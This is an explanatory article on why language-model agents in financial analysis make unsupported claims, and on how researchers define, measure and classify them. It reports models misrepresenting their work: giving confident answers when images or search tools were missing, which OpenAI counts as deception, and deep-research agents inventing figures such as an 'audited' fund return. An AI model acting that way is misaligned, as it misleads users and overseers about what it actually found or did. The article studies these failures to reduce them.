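# Unsupported claims by language-model agents working on financial data: causes, measurement and effects on decisions

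## What is an unsupported claim in a financial analysis?

An unsupported claim in a financial analysis is a statement that the evidence available to the analyst does not back. The analyst may be a person but is increasingly an agent, which is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that works in several steps and can call tools such as search, document retrieval and code. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents now read market data, write investment theses, size positions and place orders, some of them with real money. Other agents answer simpler questions, such as how much debt a company carries or whether its margins are improving.

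A language model writes equally fluently whether or not evidence supports its claims. A revenue figure copied from audited accounts looks the same as one with no source. To tell them apart, a reader has to check the evidence, which requires knowing how the agent worked and what it read.

### From question to answer

*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that traces agents' numbers back to company filings, puts every model through the same four steps: retrieve, extract, calculate and write.

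The first step is retrieval, because the filings are far too long to give to the model whole. The researchers split 2,163 documents into 41,726 passages. The model writes up to six search queries, and a search program adds the five passages that best match the words of each query to the model's input. Answering from retrieved passages is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In the extraction step, the model quotes each line it uses and decides whether the printed number is in dollars, thousands or millions. It then picks a formula for any figure that must be calculated, and the harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools and instructions, does the arithmetic. Finally, the model writes a short report with citations.

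Other agents have more freedom to search the open web, write their own code and retrieve more documents when the first batch is not enough. They still do the same four jobs, and an error in one job carries into the jobs that follow. For example, if an agent retrieves last year's figure by mistake, correct arithmetic will still produce last year's ratio. *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2026) lists the skills a model needs to work with company filings: finding a passage in a very long document, reading tables, reasoning with numbers and keeping track of time.

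### The documents

For US companies, the main evidence is their filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator. The annual report, Form 10-K, contains the audited financial statements and management's discussion and analysis, in which executives explain the year's results. Companies file a shorter report, Form 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters but not the fourth, so an agent that needs fourth-quarter revenue usually has to subtract the first nine months' revenue from the full year's. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report half-yearly instead of quarterly, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026). A company's chief executive and finance chief must certify its reports, but the SEC "does not vouch for the accuracy" of them, according to its investor guide, *How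 to Read a 10-K/10-Q*.

Investment managers who control at least $100 million in listed US securities disclose their holdings on Form 13F within 45 days of the end of each quarter, giving the number of shares and the market value of each holding. They have reported values to the nearest dollar since January 2023. Before that they reported in thousands of dollars, so anyone who misses the change will misstate values by a factor of a thousand. The SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026) warn filers that acceptance by the electronic filing system means only that the document arrived, not that its contents are right.

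Companies and managers sometimes revise their filings. A restated figure replaces an earlier one for the same item and period after a correction or a change in accounting. The old filing stays in the public database, so an agent can find two official figures for the same item and period.

XBRL is a system of machine-readable tags that identify a figure's company, accounting concept, period and unit, so a program can check what the number refers to. But coverage is partial, and Zhu and colleagues had to write their own rules for 13F holdings and tables of executives' deferred pay because the available tags did not capture what those numbers mean.

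### Support and truth

People commonly call a language model's bad claims *hallucinations*, without distinguishing claims that the evidence doesn't support from claims that are false. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) separates faithfulness errors, where the output departs from the material the model received, from factuality errors, where it conflicts with the real world. It also acknowledges that the published schemes overlap and that the field hasn't yet settled on its categories.

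All four combinations of answers occur in practice. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticFinBench*, a benchmark of 230 financial requests from real users, print several cases. An agent running the model Kimi K3 had retrieved a price for the toy maker Pop Mart: HK$155.1 at the close on 21 September 2026. Repeating that price with that date would have been both supported and true. What the agent wrote was that the stock was up 16.6% for the year. JPMorgan research among its own search results had the stock down 18% in August, and together with the September price this implies a fall of about 17%. The claim was neither supported nor true. (The digits suggest a lost minus sign, though nothing in the published record settles how the error arose.)

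GPT-6 Astra, explaining why a property group's fees dry up when capital is expensive, wrote that a company's cost of capital covers the return its shareholders expect as well as the interest on its debt. That is correct, but nothing the agent had retrieved contained it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made a claim that was supported by its source but wrong. Asked about a chapter of Benjamin Graham's *The Intelligent Investor*, it wrote that inflation averaged roughly 3% from 1915 to 1970. It had copied the figure accurately from reading notes it found online, but the book gives about 2.5%.

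Which of these is a hallucination depends on the definition. *AgenticFinBench* counts a claim as a hallucination only if nothing in the record of the agent's work supports it and outside evidence refutes it. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), a system that checks answers about financial documents, counts every claim that the retrieved evidence contradicts or does not address. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines the difference formally for general-knowledge questions. On the strict criterion, a model's answer is a hallucination if the reference answer R fails to establish some claim c in it (R ⊭ c). On the factual criterion, it is a hallucination only if R contradicts some c (R ⊨ ¬c), or if some c is a specific factual statement that is false.

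| Claim | Unsupported and refuted (*AgenticFinBench*) | Unsupported (Guo and colleagues) | False (Valjakka and colleagues, factual criterion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported and true: Pop Mart's closing price | no | no | no |
| Unsupported but true: cost of capital | no | hallucination | no |
| Supported but false: 3% inflation | no | no | hallucination |
| Unsupported and false: Pop Mart up 16.6% | hallucination | hallucination | hallucination |

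The measured hallucination rate depends heavily on whether the definition covers all unsupported claims or only false ones. If *AgenticFinBench* had treated every claim without evidence as a hallucination, between 43% and 91% of the flagged claims, depending on the agent, would have been true. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers for factual correctness, then had seven LLM judges (language models that score another model's output) do the same. For most pairings of judge and answering model, the judge agreed more with the human labels when its instructions asked about truth instead of support. Some of the apparent judging errors therefore arose because the judges were asked a different question from the human labelers. Valjakka and colleagues accept that support is often the right test for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

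A true claim without evidence is hardly a problem when it only defines a term such as cost of capital. In *AgenticFinBench*, true claims without evidence made up about 36% of all claims on the two easier levels of question and 13% to 16% on the two harder ones, averaged over 18 agents, probably because easy questions often ask for textbook knowledge that a model can give from memory. But when a revenue figure has no source, the reader has to redo the search to tell whether the agent recalled it correctly or invented it. Ren and colleagues also hold finance to a stricter standard than being right: someone other than the decision-maker must be able to trace a decision to the evidence available when it was made. In addition, an auditor cannot always determine whether a claim is true. When Kimi K3 wrote that core property assets yield 5% to 5.5% in a period of high interest rates, the auditor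 could neither confirm nor refute the range. It is usually easier to determine whether a claim is supported than whether it is true, which is a good practical reason to define an unsupported claim without reference to its truth.

### One sentence, four claims

Take an invented sentence about an invented company: "Revenue rose 12% to $4.2 billion in 2025, mainly because of price increases." It reads as one statement, but parts of it could be right while others are wrong. The instructions for splitting answers in *AgenticFinBench* call for a cut wherever one part could stand without the other, with one value or one causal assertion per claim and the company, measure and period kept in each. By that rule, and counting what the last clause takes for granted, the sentence contains four claims:

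1. The company's revenue in 2025 was $4.2 billion.
2. That was 12% more than in 2024.
3. The company raised its prices.
4. The price increases account for most of the rise.

The evidence for the revenue figure is the income statement in the 10-K for 2025. A "4.2" in the filing supports the claim only if it is total revenue for the whole company, for the full fiscal year, in the right unit. Researchers have turned this requirement into a formal test. If the number has an XBRL tag, the tag shows most of these details.

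Checking the growth rate requires the 2024 revenue and a calculation. Revenue of $4.2 billion after a 12% rise implies about $3.75 billion in 2024, or roughly $3.69 billion to $3.81 billion allowing for rounding in both numbers. A correct calculation from supported inputs is supported even if "12%" does not appear in the filing. Guo and colleagues check such claims by matching them to one of 47 formula templates, fetching the inputs from table cells and recomputing, with a tolerance of 0.5% for rounding. If the company has since restated its 2024 revenue as $3.8 billion, growth was 10.5%, and an agent that used the 2024 figure from the older report has the wrong answer even though every input comes from an official document.

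A reader can fairly easily check that prices went up by looking in management's discussion or the company's announcements. The claim that higher prices explain most of the growth is the hardest of the four to check. The best evidence would be a breakdown by management showing, for example, that $300 million of the $450 million increase came from higher prices and $150 million from selling more, which would support "mainly". If management wrote only that growth reflected higher prices and higher volumes, the evidence supports only "partly". Even the breakdown is the company's own account, so strictly it supports "management attributes most of the rise to prices". Whether that attribution is true depends on what revenue would have been at the old prices, which no filing reports. Higher prices may have driven away customers who would otherwise have bought more.

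Checks designed for figures are little help with causal claims. Guo and colleagues distinguish six types of claim (numerical, temporal, entity-attribute, comparative, regulatory and computational), none of which is causal. However, *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which uses a language model to judge summaries of financial texts, treats invented cause and effect as a separate category of error.

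### Five kinds of unsupported claim

How to fix an unsupported claim depends on what went wrong. In a fabrication, the model makes up the content. For example, the agent writes $4.2 billion without having found the 2025 report. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark on SEC filings, has categories for made-up numbers, ratings and years, and for made-up trends across several periods.

Misattribution means presenting a real number as a measure of the wrong thing. The $4.2 billion might be the revenue of the largest division, or the group's revenue up to September. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 gave Exxon Mobil's current debt as $4,892 million, which was actually its long-term debt due within one year. The reference figure for current debt was $4,955 million, close enough that few readers would question the answer.

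A miscalculation uses the right inputs but calculates the result incorrectly. For example, dividing the $450 million rise by 2025 revenue instead of 2024 revenue gives an incorrect growth rate of 10.7%.

Over-inference is making a claim that the evidence suggests but does not establish. An agent does this if its source says "higher prices and volumes" and it writes "mainly because of price increases". *Fin-RATE* uses the label "excessive inference" for conclusions that are speculative or too general for the facts.

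Claims based on stale data are hard to classify, because a document does support the figure, but a restatement has replaced it or a newer report has come out. A 13F can be six weeks out of date on the day it appears, so "the fund owns two million shares" may be wrong even when "the fund owned two million shares on 30 June" is correct. *K-FinHallu* (2026), a benchmark for Korean finance, describes a field test of a working RAG service in which outdated reference documents counted as errors alongside hallucinations. An old filing can fully support a claim that gives the figure's date, but not the same claim with the date removed or replaced by "latest".

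The categories of unsupported claim overlap. If an agent presents 2024 revenue as 2025 revenue because it never found the newer report, one reviewer may classify the error as misattribution and another as stale data. Published schemes also divide errors differently. *FRED* (2025) adapts a general list of six error types. It merges three of them (invented, subjective and unverifiable) because they lack clear criteria, and adds temporal and numerical errors because they are common in finance. *From Tokens to Semantics* uses ten categories. Two studies' counts of "numerical errors" may therefore not be comparable.

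### Forecasts and opinions

Suppose the analysis continues: "Revenue will reach $4.7 billion in 2026, and the shares look cheap." No filing can support the forecast the way an income statement supports a reported figure, and nobody can know at the time of writing whether it will prove true. No single fact can confirm the opinion that the shares look cheap. *AgenticFinBench* excludes forecasts, opinions and recommendations when it splits an answer into claims, and judges the quality of the reasoning separately.

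That exclusion applies only to the assumption that growth will continue. The starting figure of $4.2 billion is an ordinary claim, and so is the arithmetic, since another year of 12% growth does give $4.7 billion. "Management expects 12% growth" is a claim about what management said, which a checker can look up. The forecast can still be poor when all of these claims are correct, so the reader needs the reasons for the assumption and a plain label marking it as one.

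Labeling a forecast matters because an unlabeled one reads as a statement of fact. Something similar happened to the inflation figure that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash copied. In Graham's book, 3% was an assumption about future inflation, but the reading notes listed it as the historical average.

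## Why do language models state figures they have no evidence for?

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next words in a huge collection of web pages, books and other documents, which produces a base model. In real documents, "Revenue for the second quarter was $" is nearly always followed by a number, so the model learns to continue with one. It can pick up this pattern from millions of examples, but it can learn the particular number only from documents that contain it.

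A model can usually recall Apple's annual revenue because thousands of articles repeat it. A small company's revenue for one quarter of 2017 may appear in only one filing and one press release. The model has then learned what such a figure looks like but not the figure itself, and it will tend to produce a number anyway, probably one of about the right size. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example from outside finance in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

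Early tests in finance relied on the same sort of recall. In *Deficiency of Large Language Models in Finance*, Kang and Liu (2023) asked off-the-shelf models to explain financial terms and give historical stock prices, and reported serious hallucination. One remedy they tried was to have the model write a query that fetches the price. Agents now do this routinely, so the 2023 results are mostly of historical interest, but a model can still rely only on its memory when the lookup fails.

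### Why correct training data would not be enough

Language models copy some of the mistakes in their training text. But Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model should be expected to make errors even if all its training text were correct.

The proof links writing a valid statement to recognizing one. Take all the plausible statements of some kind and divide them into a valid set V and an erroneous set E. Now set a test in which half the statements come from the (correct) training text and half are random picks from E. Any language model can take this test: count it as labeling a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of erroneous statements. Write err_iiv for the share of the test it gets wrong (IIV stands for "Is-It-Valid") and err for the probability that it generates an error when it writes. Then

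err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

For false statements, the factor of 2 arises because they make up only half the test. Suppose the model labels 30% of them valid. These mistakes add 15 percentage points to the test's error rate. But each of the mislabeled statements has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they account for more than 30% of what the model writes. The same reasoning applies to the true statements that the model rejects, apart from the two correction terms.

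The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, and a revenue figure has far more. The term δ measures miscalibration, which here means the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their share of the training text. Pretraining pushes δ toward zero, because a model that gave those statements too much probability overall could improve its predictions by scaling their probabilities down.

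A model that cannot tell a company's true quarterly revenue from a plausible wrong figure will also write wrong figures. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern and cannot be worked out from one another. A base model's error rate on these facts is at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once in the training data. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), but it did not cover questions or "I don't know" answers.

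The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If many items in a sample turned up only once, many others probably exist that did not turn up at all. Suppose 20% of the statements about quarterly revenue in the training text concern a company and quarter mentioned nowhere else in it. Then about 20% of further statements from the same source would concern quarters that the training text never covered, and for those the model has nothing to recall. (The facts seen once are a way of estimating how much is missing. They are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong.)

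The exact bound also subtracts a term for sampling error, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. This term is nearly 12 percentage points when N is one million and about 1.5 when N is 100 million. If 20% of 100 million examples were seen once, a well-calibrated model would get at least about 18% of birthdays wrong.

Company figures only partly fit the assumption that facts are arbitrary. A quarter's revenue is usually close to the previous quarter's, and the four quarters add up to the year, so a model can estimate revenue for a quarter it never saw. Its guesses are therefore more believable, but they are seldom exactly right.

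Kalai and colleagues also discuss errors that models make when they have the information they need. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The task is hard partly because models process text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly. A model that misreads a table or miscalculates a ratio is also mishandling evidence it has.

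### Why guessing survives later training

After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it useful and to reduce its errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after this training because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a model scores higher on average by answering, even if it has only a 5% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for "I don't know", but its rubric may still rate that response below an answer with invented details.

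They propose that a test should announce a confidence threshold t and charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with one point for a right answer and zero for abstaining. A model whose chance of being right is p then expects to score

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold written into the instructions, since a model cannot choose the right amount of caution if it doesn't know the cost of an error. They also want it in the main benchmarks. A separate hallucination test would have little influence, they argue, while the tests that everyone competes on still reward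 guessing.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results that allow a rough check of how much the grading rule matters. The models answered SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without web access. In the table below, abstentions are the questions left after subtracting right and wrong answers, and the last column applies a penalty of 3 points per error.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score per 100 questions if an error costs 3 |
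|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | −84 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | −65 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −56 |

Ordinary grading puts o4-mini slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini, although o4-mini was wrong almost three times as often. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language version of the argument, uses the same pair to make this point. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, all four models would have done better to abstain from every question. This is a little unfair to the models, since they hadn't been told about such a penalty. Still, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered only 48 of every 100 questions and got 26 of those wrong, so it abstained often but wasn't very good at choosing which questions to skip.

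Newer models do not always abstain more. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 expert-level questions in fields including business and law, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a fully correct one. The rate was about 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The rate excludes questions the model answered correctly, so a model that knew nearly every answer could still score 86% if it usually guessed on the rest.

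### How far the theory reaches

Kalai and colleagues dispute the conclusion, reached by several writers, that hallucination is inevitable. Their counterexample is a program that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". Their theorem implies only that such a program is badly calibrated as a model of its training text. They also cite proofs by other researchers that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The second limitation seems acceptable in financial work, since an analyst can do without the full range if the agent's figures all come from its documents.

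A follow-up paper, *Innovation* (2026), points out that the 2023 paper's framework has no notion of truth. In that framework, a fact is whatever can occur in the source of the training documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement that is not in Wikipedia. A correct fourth-quarter revenue figure calculated by subtraction is therefore a hallucination if no document in the source contains it. The 2025 paper is more flexible because its main result holds for any division of statements into valid ones and errors.

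The grading argument has less direct support than the theorems. The survey of ten benchmarks shows that the incentive to guess exists, but not how strongly it affects the models. The SimpleQA results fit the argument, but o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini differ in many ways besides their willingness to abstain.

The proposed scoring rule also needs a model whose confidence matches its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues reprint results showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good outputs. If a model is 95% confident in each figure in a set but only 60% of them are right, then with the threshold at 0.9 it would answer every time and lose an average of 3 points per answer.

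### Answering when the input is missing

Financial agents often work with incomplete input. An attachment fails to load, a data service returns an error or a filing isn't in the collection. OpenAI tested a simple version of this problem by deleting the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. In a second test, the models had to browse the web to answer, but the browsing tool returned only errors. The table combines these results with those in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2. OpenAI counts all these failures as deception, meaning that the answer misrepresents what the model did or how it reasoned.

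| Model (reasoning version) | Image missing | Browsing tool broken |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 86.7% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 9% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.3% with a strict output format, 34.1% with a lenient one | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% with a strict output format, 54% with a lenient one | 9.1% |

GPT-5 improved on o3 after OpenAI trained it on tasks it could not complete, some with disabled tools or missing content, and rewarded it for admitting this. Yet when images were missing and the output format was strict, GPT-5.2 did about as badly as o3. OpenAI attributes this to instructions in some questions, such as "Only output an integer", which the model followed instead of abstaining. This can only be part of the reason, because GPT-5.2 also did worse than GPT-5.1 when the format was lenient. The comparison with GPT-5 is less exact because OpenAI did not publish that model's results by format.

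Strict formats are common in finance, where a program may require one number for each cell of a spreadsheet. If the format has no way to enter "not found", the model has to break an instruction to abstain. Allowing that entry is easy, though the lenient results suggest that it won't stop every invented answer.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that gave models tasks that normally require a search, but made the search tool unavailable. OpenAI counted how often the final message failed to acknowledge this. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's messages did so ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra's, though this ratio does not show how often Astra failed. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions it uses in its products to discourage this behavior.

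Failures like these barely show up in measurements of ordinary use. OpenAI reports a hallucination rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 on financial and tax questions with browsing enabled, based on another model using the web to check the answers for factual errors. Because that rate describes a model with working tools, it is a poor guide to what happens when the search fails or the filing is missing.

Benchmarks can even reward answers to questions with missing input. The Decoder, a news site about AI, describes a study in which researchers gave GPT-5.1 visual questions without their images. The model scored higher when nobody mentioned the missing image than when the researchers told it to guess. Clues in the wording of a question can be enough for a good score. The researchers add that readers cannot tell from the model's written reasoning whether it is describing a real image. Financial questions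 also contain clues, since a company's name and a year greatly narrow the range of its likely revenue.

### Invented content in research reports

A deep-research agent searches the web over many steps and writes a long report. It has many chances to run out of evidence, and it usually has a fixed outline to fill. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues at the electronics company OPPO studied how such reports fail. They built a benchmark called FINDER, with 100 tasks and 419 checklist items, and used about 1,000 reports to develop DEFT, a classification of failures. Five language models read records of the agents' work and proposed labels, which human experts helped refine into 14 categories.

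| Stage | Share of all labeled failures | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 28.1% | shallow analysis 11.1%, misunderstood request 10.6%, rigid plan 5.6%, narrow scope 0.9% |
| Retrieval | 33.1% | too little outside information 16.3%, no verification 8.7%, poorly integrated sources 2.9%, poorly presented sources 2.9%, poor use of what the agent found 2.3% |
| Generation | 38.8% | invented content 19.0%, wrong style or format 10.7%, weak rigor 4.3%, repetition 2.5%, poor structure 2.3% |

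Invented content is the largest category, at 19% of the labeled failures. This figure does not show what share of all reports or claims were invented. The agents are from 2025, and results for current ones may differ.

In one published financial case, Kimi K2 had to write an essay comparing the investors Duan Yongping, Warren Buffett and Charlie Munger, with "authoritative empirical data support". It wrote that Duan's family fund had earned an audited return of 30.2% a year in US dollars between 2003 and 2023. Duan invests privately, and detailed performance figures are generally not public, so the reviewers judged that the model had probably made the number up. They had similar doubts about a $60 million Apple position that Duan supposedly built within six weeks and about a rule on leverage that the essay attributed to Munger.

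The decimal place and the word "audited" make the return look more reliable than "about 30%" would, although neither adds evidence. The request probably contributed, since it called for data that no public source could supply. DEFT's name for the category, "strategic content fabrication", suggests a purpose. The records show that a figure has no visible source, but they are weaker evidence of why the model produced it.

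In another case, the agent WebThinker had to build a model of financial risk from ten years of data and add expert interviews. Its report stated that the interbank lending network has "small-world properties", meaning that a few steps connect any two banks. The reviewers noted that this is common knowledge in the field, not a finding from the data the task called for. The statement may well be true, but the claim that the agent found it by analyzing the data is unsupported.

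Perplexity's agent had a similar problem with a review of corrosion research. It planned 11 chapters around publication databases, but it turned out not to have access to them. It kept the plan and filled the chapters with its own material. Agents that cannot change their plan when a source is missing are likely to fill in a valuation template the same way.

### When memory and documents disagree

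An agent can have the right filing in its input and still write a number from memory. The probability of each next word depends on both the supplied text and what the model learned in training, and the finished sentence doesn't show which of the two a figure came from. Kalai and colleagues note that many classifications of hallucinations have a separate category, intrinsic hallucinations, for answers that contradict the user's input.

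In the previous section's example, a restatement changed an invented company's 2024 revenue from $3.75 billion to $3.8 billion. Every article from before the restatement gives the old figure, so a model trained on those articles has seen $3.75 billion many times and $3.8 billion perhaps never. It may therefore repeat the old figure even when given the new filing. Such conflicts are probably most common for large companies, whose figures models memorize best. For small companies, the more likely problem is that the model has memorized no figure and guesses one.

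Zhang and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. In 16.3% of the failures they labeled, the agent gathered too little outside information and relied on memory or assumptions instead. Only invented content was a more common category, and the two tended to occur together. In their example, a review of genetics research from 2016 to 2025, the agent OpenManus cited mostly papers from 2015 or earlier. The financial equivalent would be describing a company's current debt from an old annual report. But these are mainly failures to search, so they do not show how often a model overrides a document it has already retrieved.

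To test directly whether a model takes a figure from a filing or from memory, researchers could change the figure in the filing and see whether the model reports the altered or the original one. Ordinary accuracy tests cannot show which source the model used, because either can give the right answer. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of the questions correctly without any documents, and a financial benchmark built on well-known companies would similarly count remembered figures as correct.

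Training a model to always prefer the document would not fully solve the problem. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed its source when it copied the wrong inflation figure from someone's reading notes, and a model that remembered the book could have caught the mistake. Making the conflict visible would help more. In *NumTrace*, the benchmark from the previous section that traces numbers back to company filings, models quote each line they use, so a reader can compare the number in the report with the quoted line.

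## Where do retrieval, table reading and calculation go wrong?

An agent that takes every figure from a filing, and none from memory, can still give a wrong answer. Suppose someone asks for the free cash flow in fiscal 2025 of the invented company with $4.2 billion in revenue. Free cash flow is the cash a business has left after running its operations and paying for long-term investments. The company's cash flow statement includes these lines, in thousands of dollars:

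| | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operating activities | 612,400 | 570,100 |
| Purchases of property and equipment | (148,300) | (121,500) |
| Capitalized software costs | (41,900) | (36,000) |

The last line is spending on software development that the company records as an investment. Free cash flow in 2025 is therefore 612.4 − 148.3 − 41.9 = $422.2 million. An agent can miss this figure in several ways, starting with a search that returns a competitor's statement. Other errors give these results:

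| Error | Agent's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| It reads the 2024 column | $412.6 million | $422.2 million |
| It loses the table's heading and takes thousands for millions | $422.2 billion | $422.2 million |
| Its formula leaves out software | $464.1 million | $422.2 million |
| It misses a later correction that cut operating cash flow by $22 million | $422.2 million | $400.2 million |

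The scale error is easy to notice here because it would make free cash flow 100 times revenue, but the other answers look ordinary. Even when the agent has the right number, it can exaggerate the change, for instance by writing that free cash flow "surged" when it rose 2.3%.

### Finding the right page

Companies fill in much the same forms every year, so their filings closely resemble one another. *Hierarchical Retrieval with Evidence Curation for Open-Domain Financial Question Answering* (Choe, Kim and Jung, 2025) gives the example of the 2023 annual reports of Amazon, Meta and Walmart, whose tables have similar titles and line items and differ mainly in the numbers. A search program that compares wording can't easily tell them apart. Last year's cash flow statement also matches a question about this year's cash flow almost as well as this year's statement does.

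Choe and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 1,389 questions about a collection of 145,897 filings. It answered 14% correctly without documents, 29% with an ordinary search by meaning, 42% with the researchers' own search method and 66% when they gave it the correct pages. Their method first chooses filings from a summary of each cover page, which gives the company, report type and period, and then searches for passages within those filings. A language model discards irrelevant passages and writes another query if information is missing.

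An agent can also find the right filing but miss the right page. Kobeissi and Langlais (2026), in *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering*, measured filing and page retrieval separately on 150 questions. The best standard method they tried found the right filing for 93% of the questions but, on average, 46% of the pages with the evidence. Confining the search to the correct filing raised the share of pages found to 60%. They also trained a program to rank pages, which found 55% of the evidence pages without being told the filing. It did well on annual reports, which made up most of its training examples, but on transcripts of earnings calls it found 10% of the pages, compared with 36% for the standard method.

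The best type of search varies with the task. Kobeissi and Langlais found the right filing for 88% of questions when they searched by meaning and 32% when they searched by keyword. In *Fin-RATE*, the benchmark on SEC filings, keyword search did better on questions about a single passage, probably because exact names and years help to locate it.

Some failures come from how a program prepares the documents. *FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that had to extract the risk factors section from NVIDIA's annual report. The section's heading appears both in the table of contents and above the text, and the first version of the program returned a 40-character stub instead of the full 114,916 characters. The same prototype later answered a question about NVIDIA's revenue with figures for its competitor AMD, because one component was still reading a sample file.

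The evidence for one answer may also be in several places. A cash flow statement gives the cash spent on equipment, but the company may have acquired more equipment through leases, which it describes in the notes. An analyst who wants to include the leased equipment needs both pages, and the search may return only one.

### Reading the table

Most systems cut filings into passages of a fixed length before searching them. Kobeissi and Langlais used passages of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with 128 tokens of overlap. If a long table runs past the end of a passage, the next passage can lack the column headings and the words "in thousands", because the overlap repeats only the last few rows.

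Models also misread complete tables. In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) gave ten small open models whole pages from recent filings and asked for one figure at a time, with the line it came from. For 875 of the questions, one of the three pages supplied contained the answer. Each model gave the right figure with a genuine quote for 17% to 83% of these questions. The models' average accuracy was 79% for current-period figures in the main financial statements, 46% for business segments and 41% for numbers in running text.

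In 944 cases, a model quoted a real line containing the number it gave, but its answer was wrong. Nandula's grading program classified 57% of these errors as the wrong scale or unit, 30% as the wrong period or column of the right line, and 13% as the wrong item. The page usually stated the units, and excluding the 30 questions where it did not lowered the share of scale and unit errors only to 54%.

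One of the column errors involved Bank of America's net change in derivatives for the first nine months of 2025. The line contained four numbers: −1,496, 636, −2,874 and 3,145. Qwen3.5-9B answered −2,874 million, but the correct figure was 3,145 million. This mistake is easy to make with quarterly reports because they often print the latest quarter and the year to date side by side, each next to the same period a year earlier. These models are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the rates are weak evidence of how the largest models perform.

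### Old and restated figures

Even a correctly read figure may be out of date. US annual reports show three years of cash flows, so most years appear in three successive reports, and companies often regroup the earlier years' figures to match a new layout. Apple's report for fiscal 2021 gives $880 million in proceeds from issuing stock in 2020 and −$126 million under "other". Its next report has no line for stock proceeds and gives "other" for 2020 as $754 million, the sum of the two. *Reclassified to Conform* (Martin, 2026) uses this as a simple example of a common problem.

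Apple's change does not affect free cash flow, because both lines concern financing. But Tesla's 2015 automotive revenue was $3,741.0 million in the 2015 report and $3,431.6 million in the 2016 report, under the same XBRL tag. The second figure is lower because Tesla had moved $309.4 million of leasing revenue to a separate line. An agent that compares the 2015 figure from the old report with the 2016 figure from the new one would be comparing a total that includes this leasing revenue with one that excludes it.

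Martin wrote a program that infers such changes from the years that consecutive reports both cover. In a random sample of 200 companies, it found that cash flow statements changed structure in 22% of pairs of consecutive annual reports, and that 194 of the companies had changed at least one statement. The exact share depends on how the program chooses among explanations that fit the same numbers. No rule requires companies to publish a machine-readable map from old lines to new ones. They describe the change in a note, if at all, so an agent that has found only the old report can't tell that a newer figure exists.

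### Choosing the formula and doing the arithmetic

Arithmetic is the easiest step to fix, because an agent can avoid most arithmetic mistakes by passing the calculations to code. Rajpurohit and colleagues tested models on financial calculations such as growth rates and ratios. Mistral-7B, a small model, got 29% of 100 problems right, and GPT-5 got 98% of 50. Python code got all of them right, but this was guaranteed because Python had also produced the reference answers.

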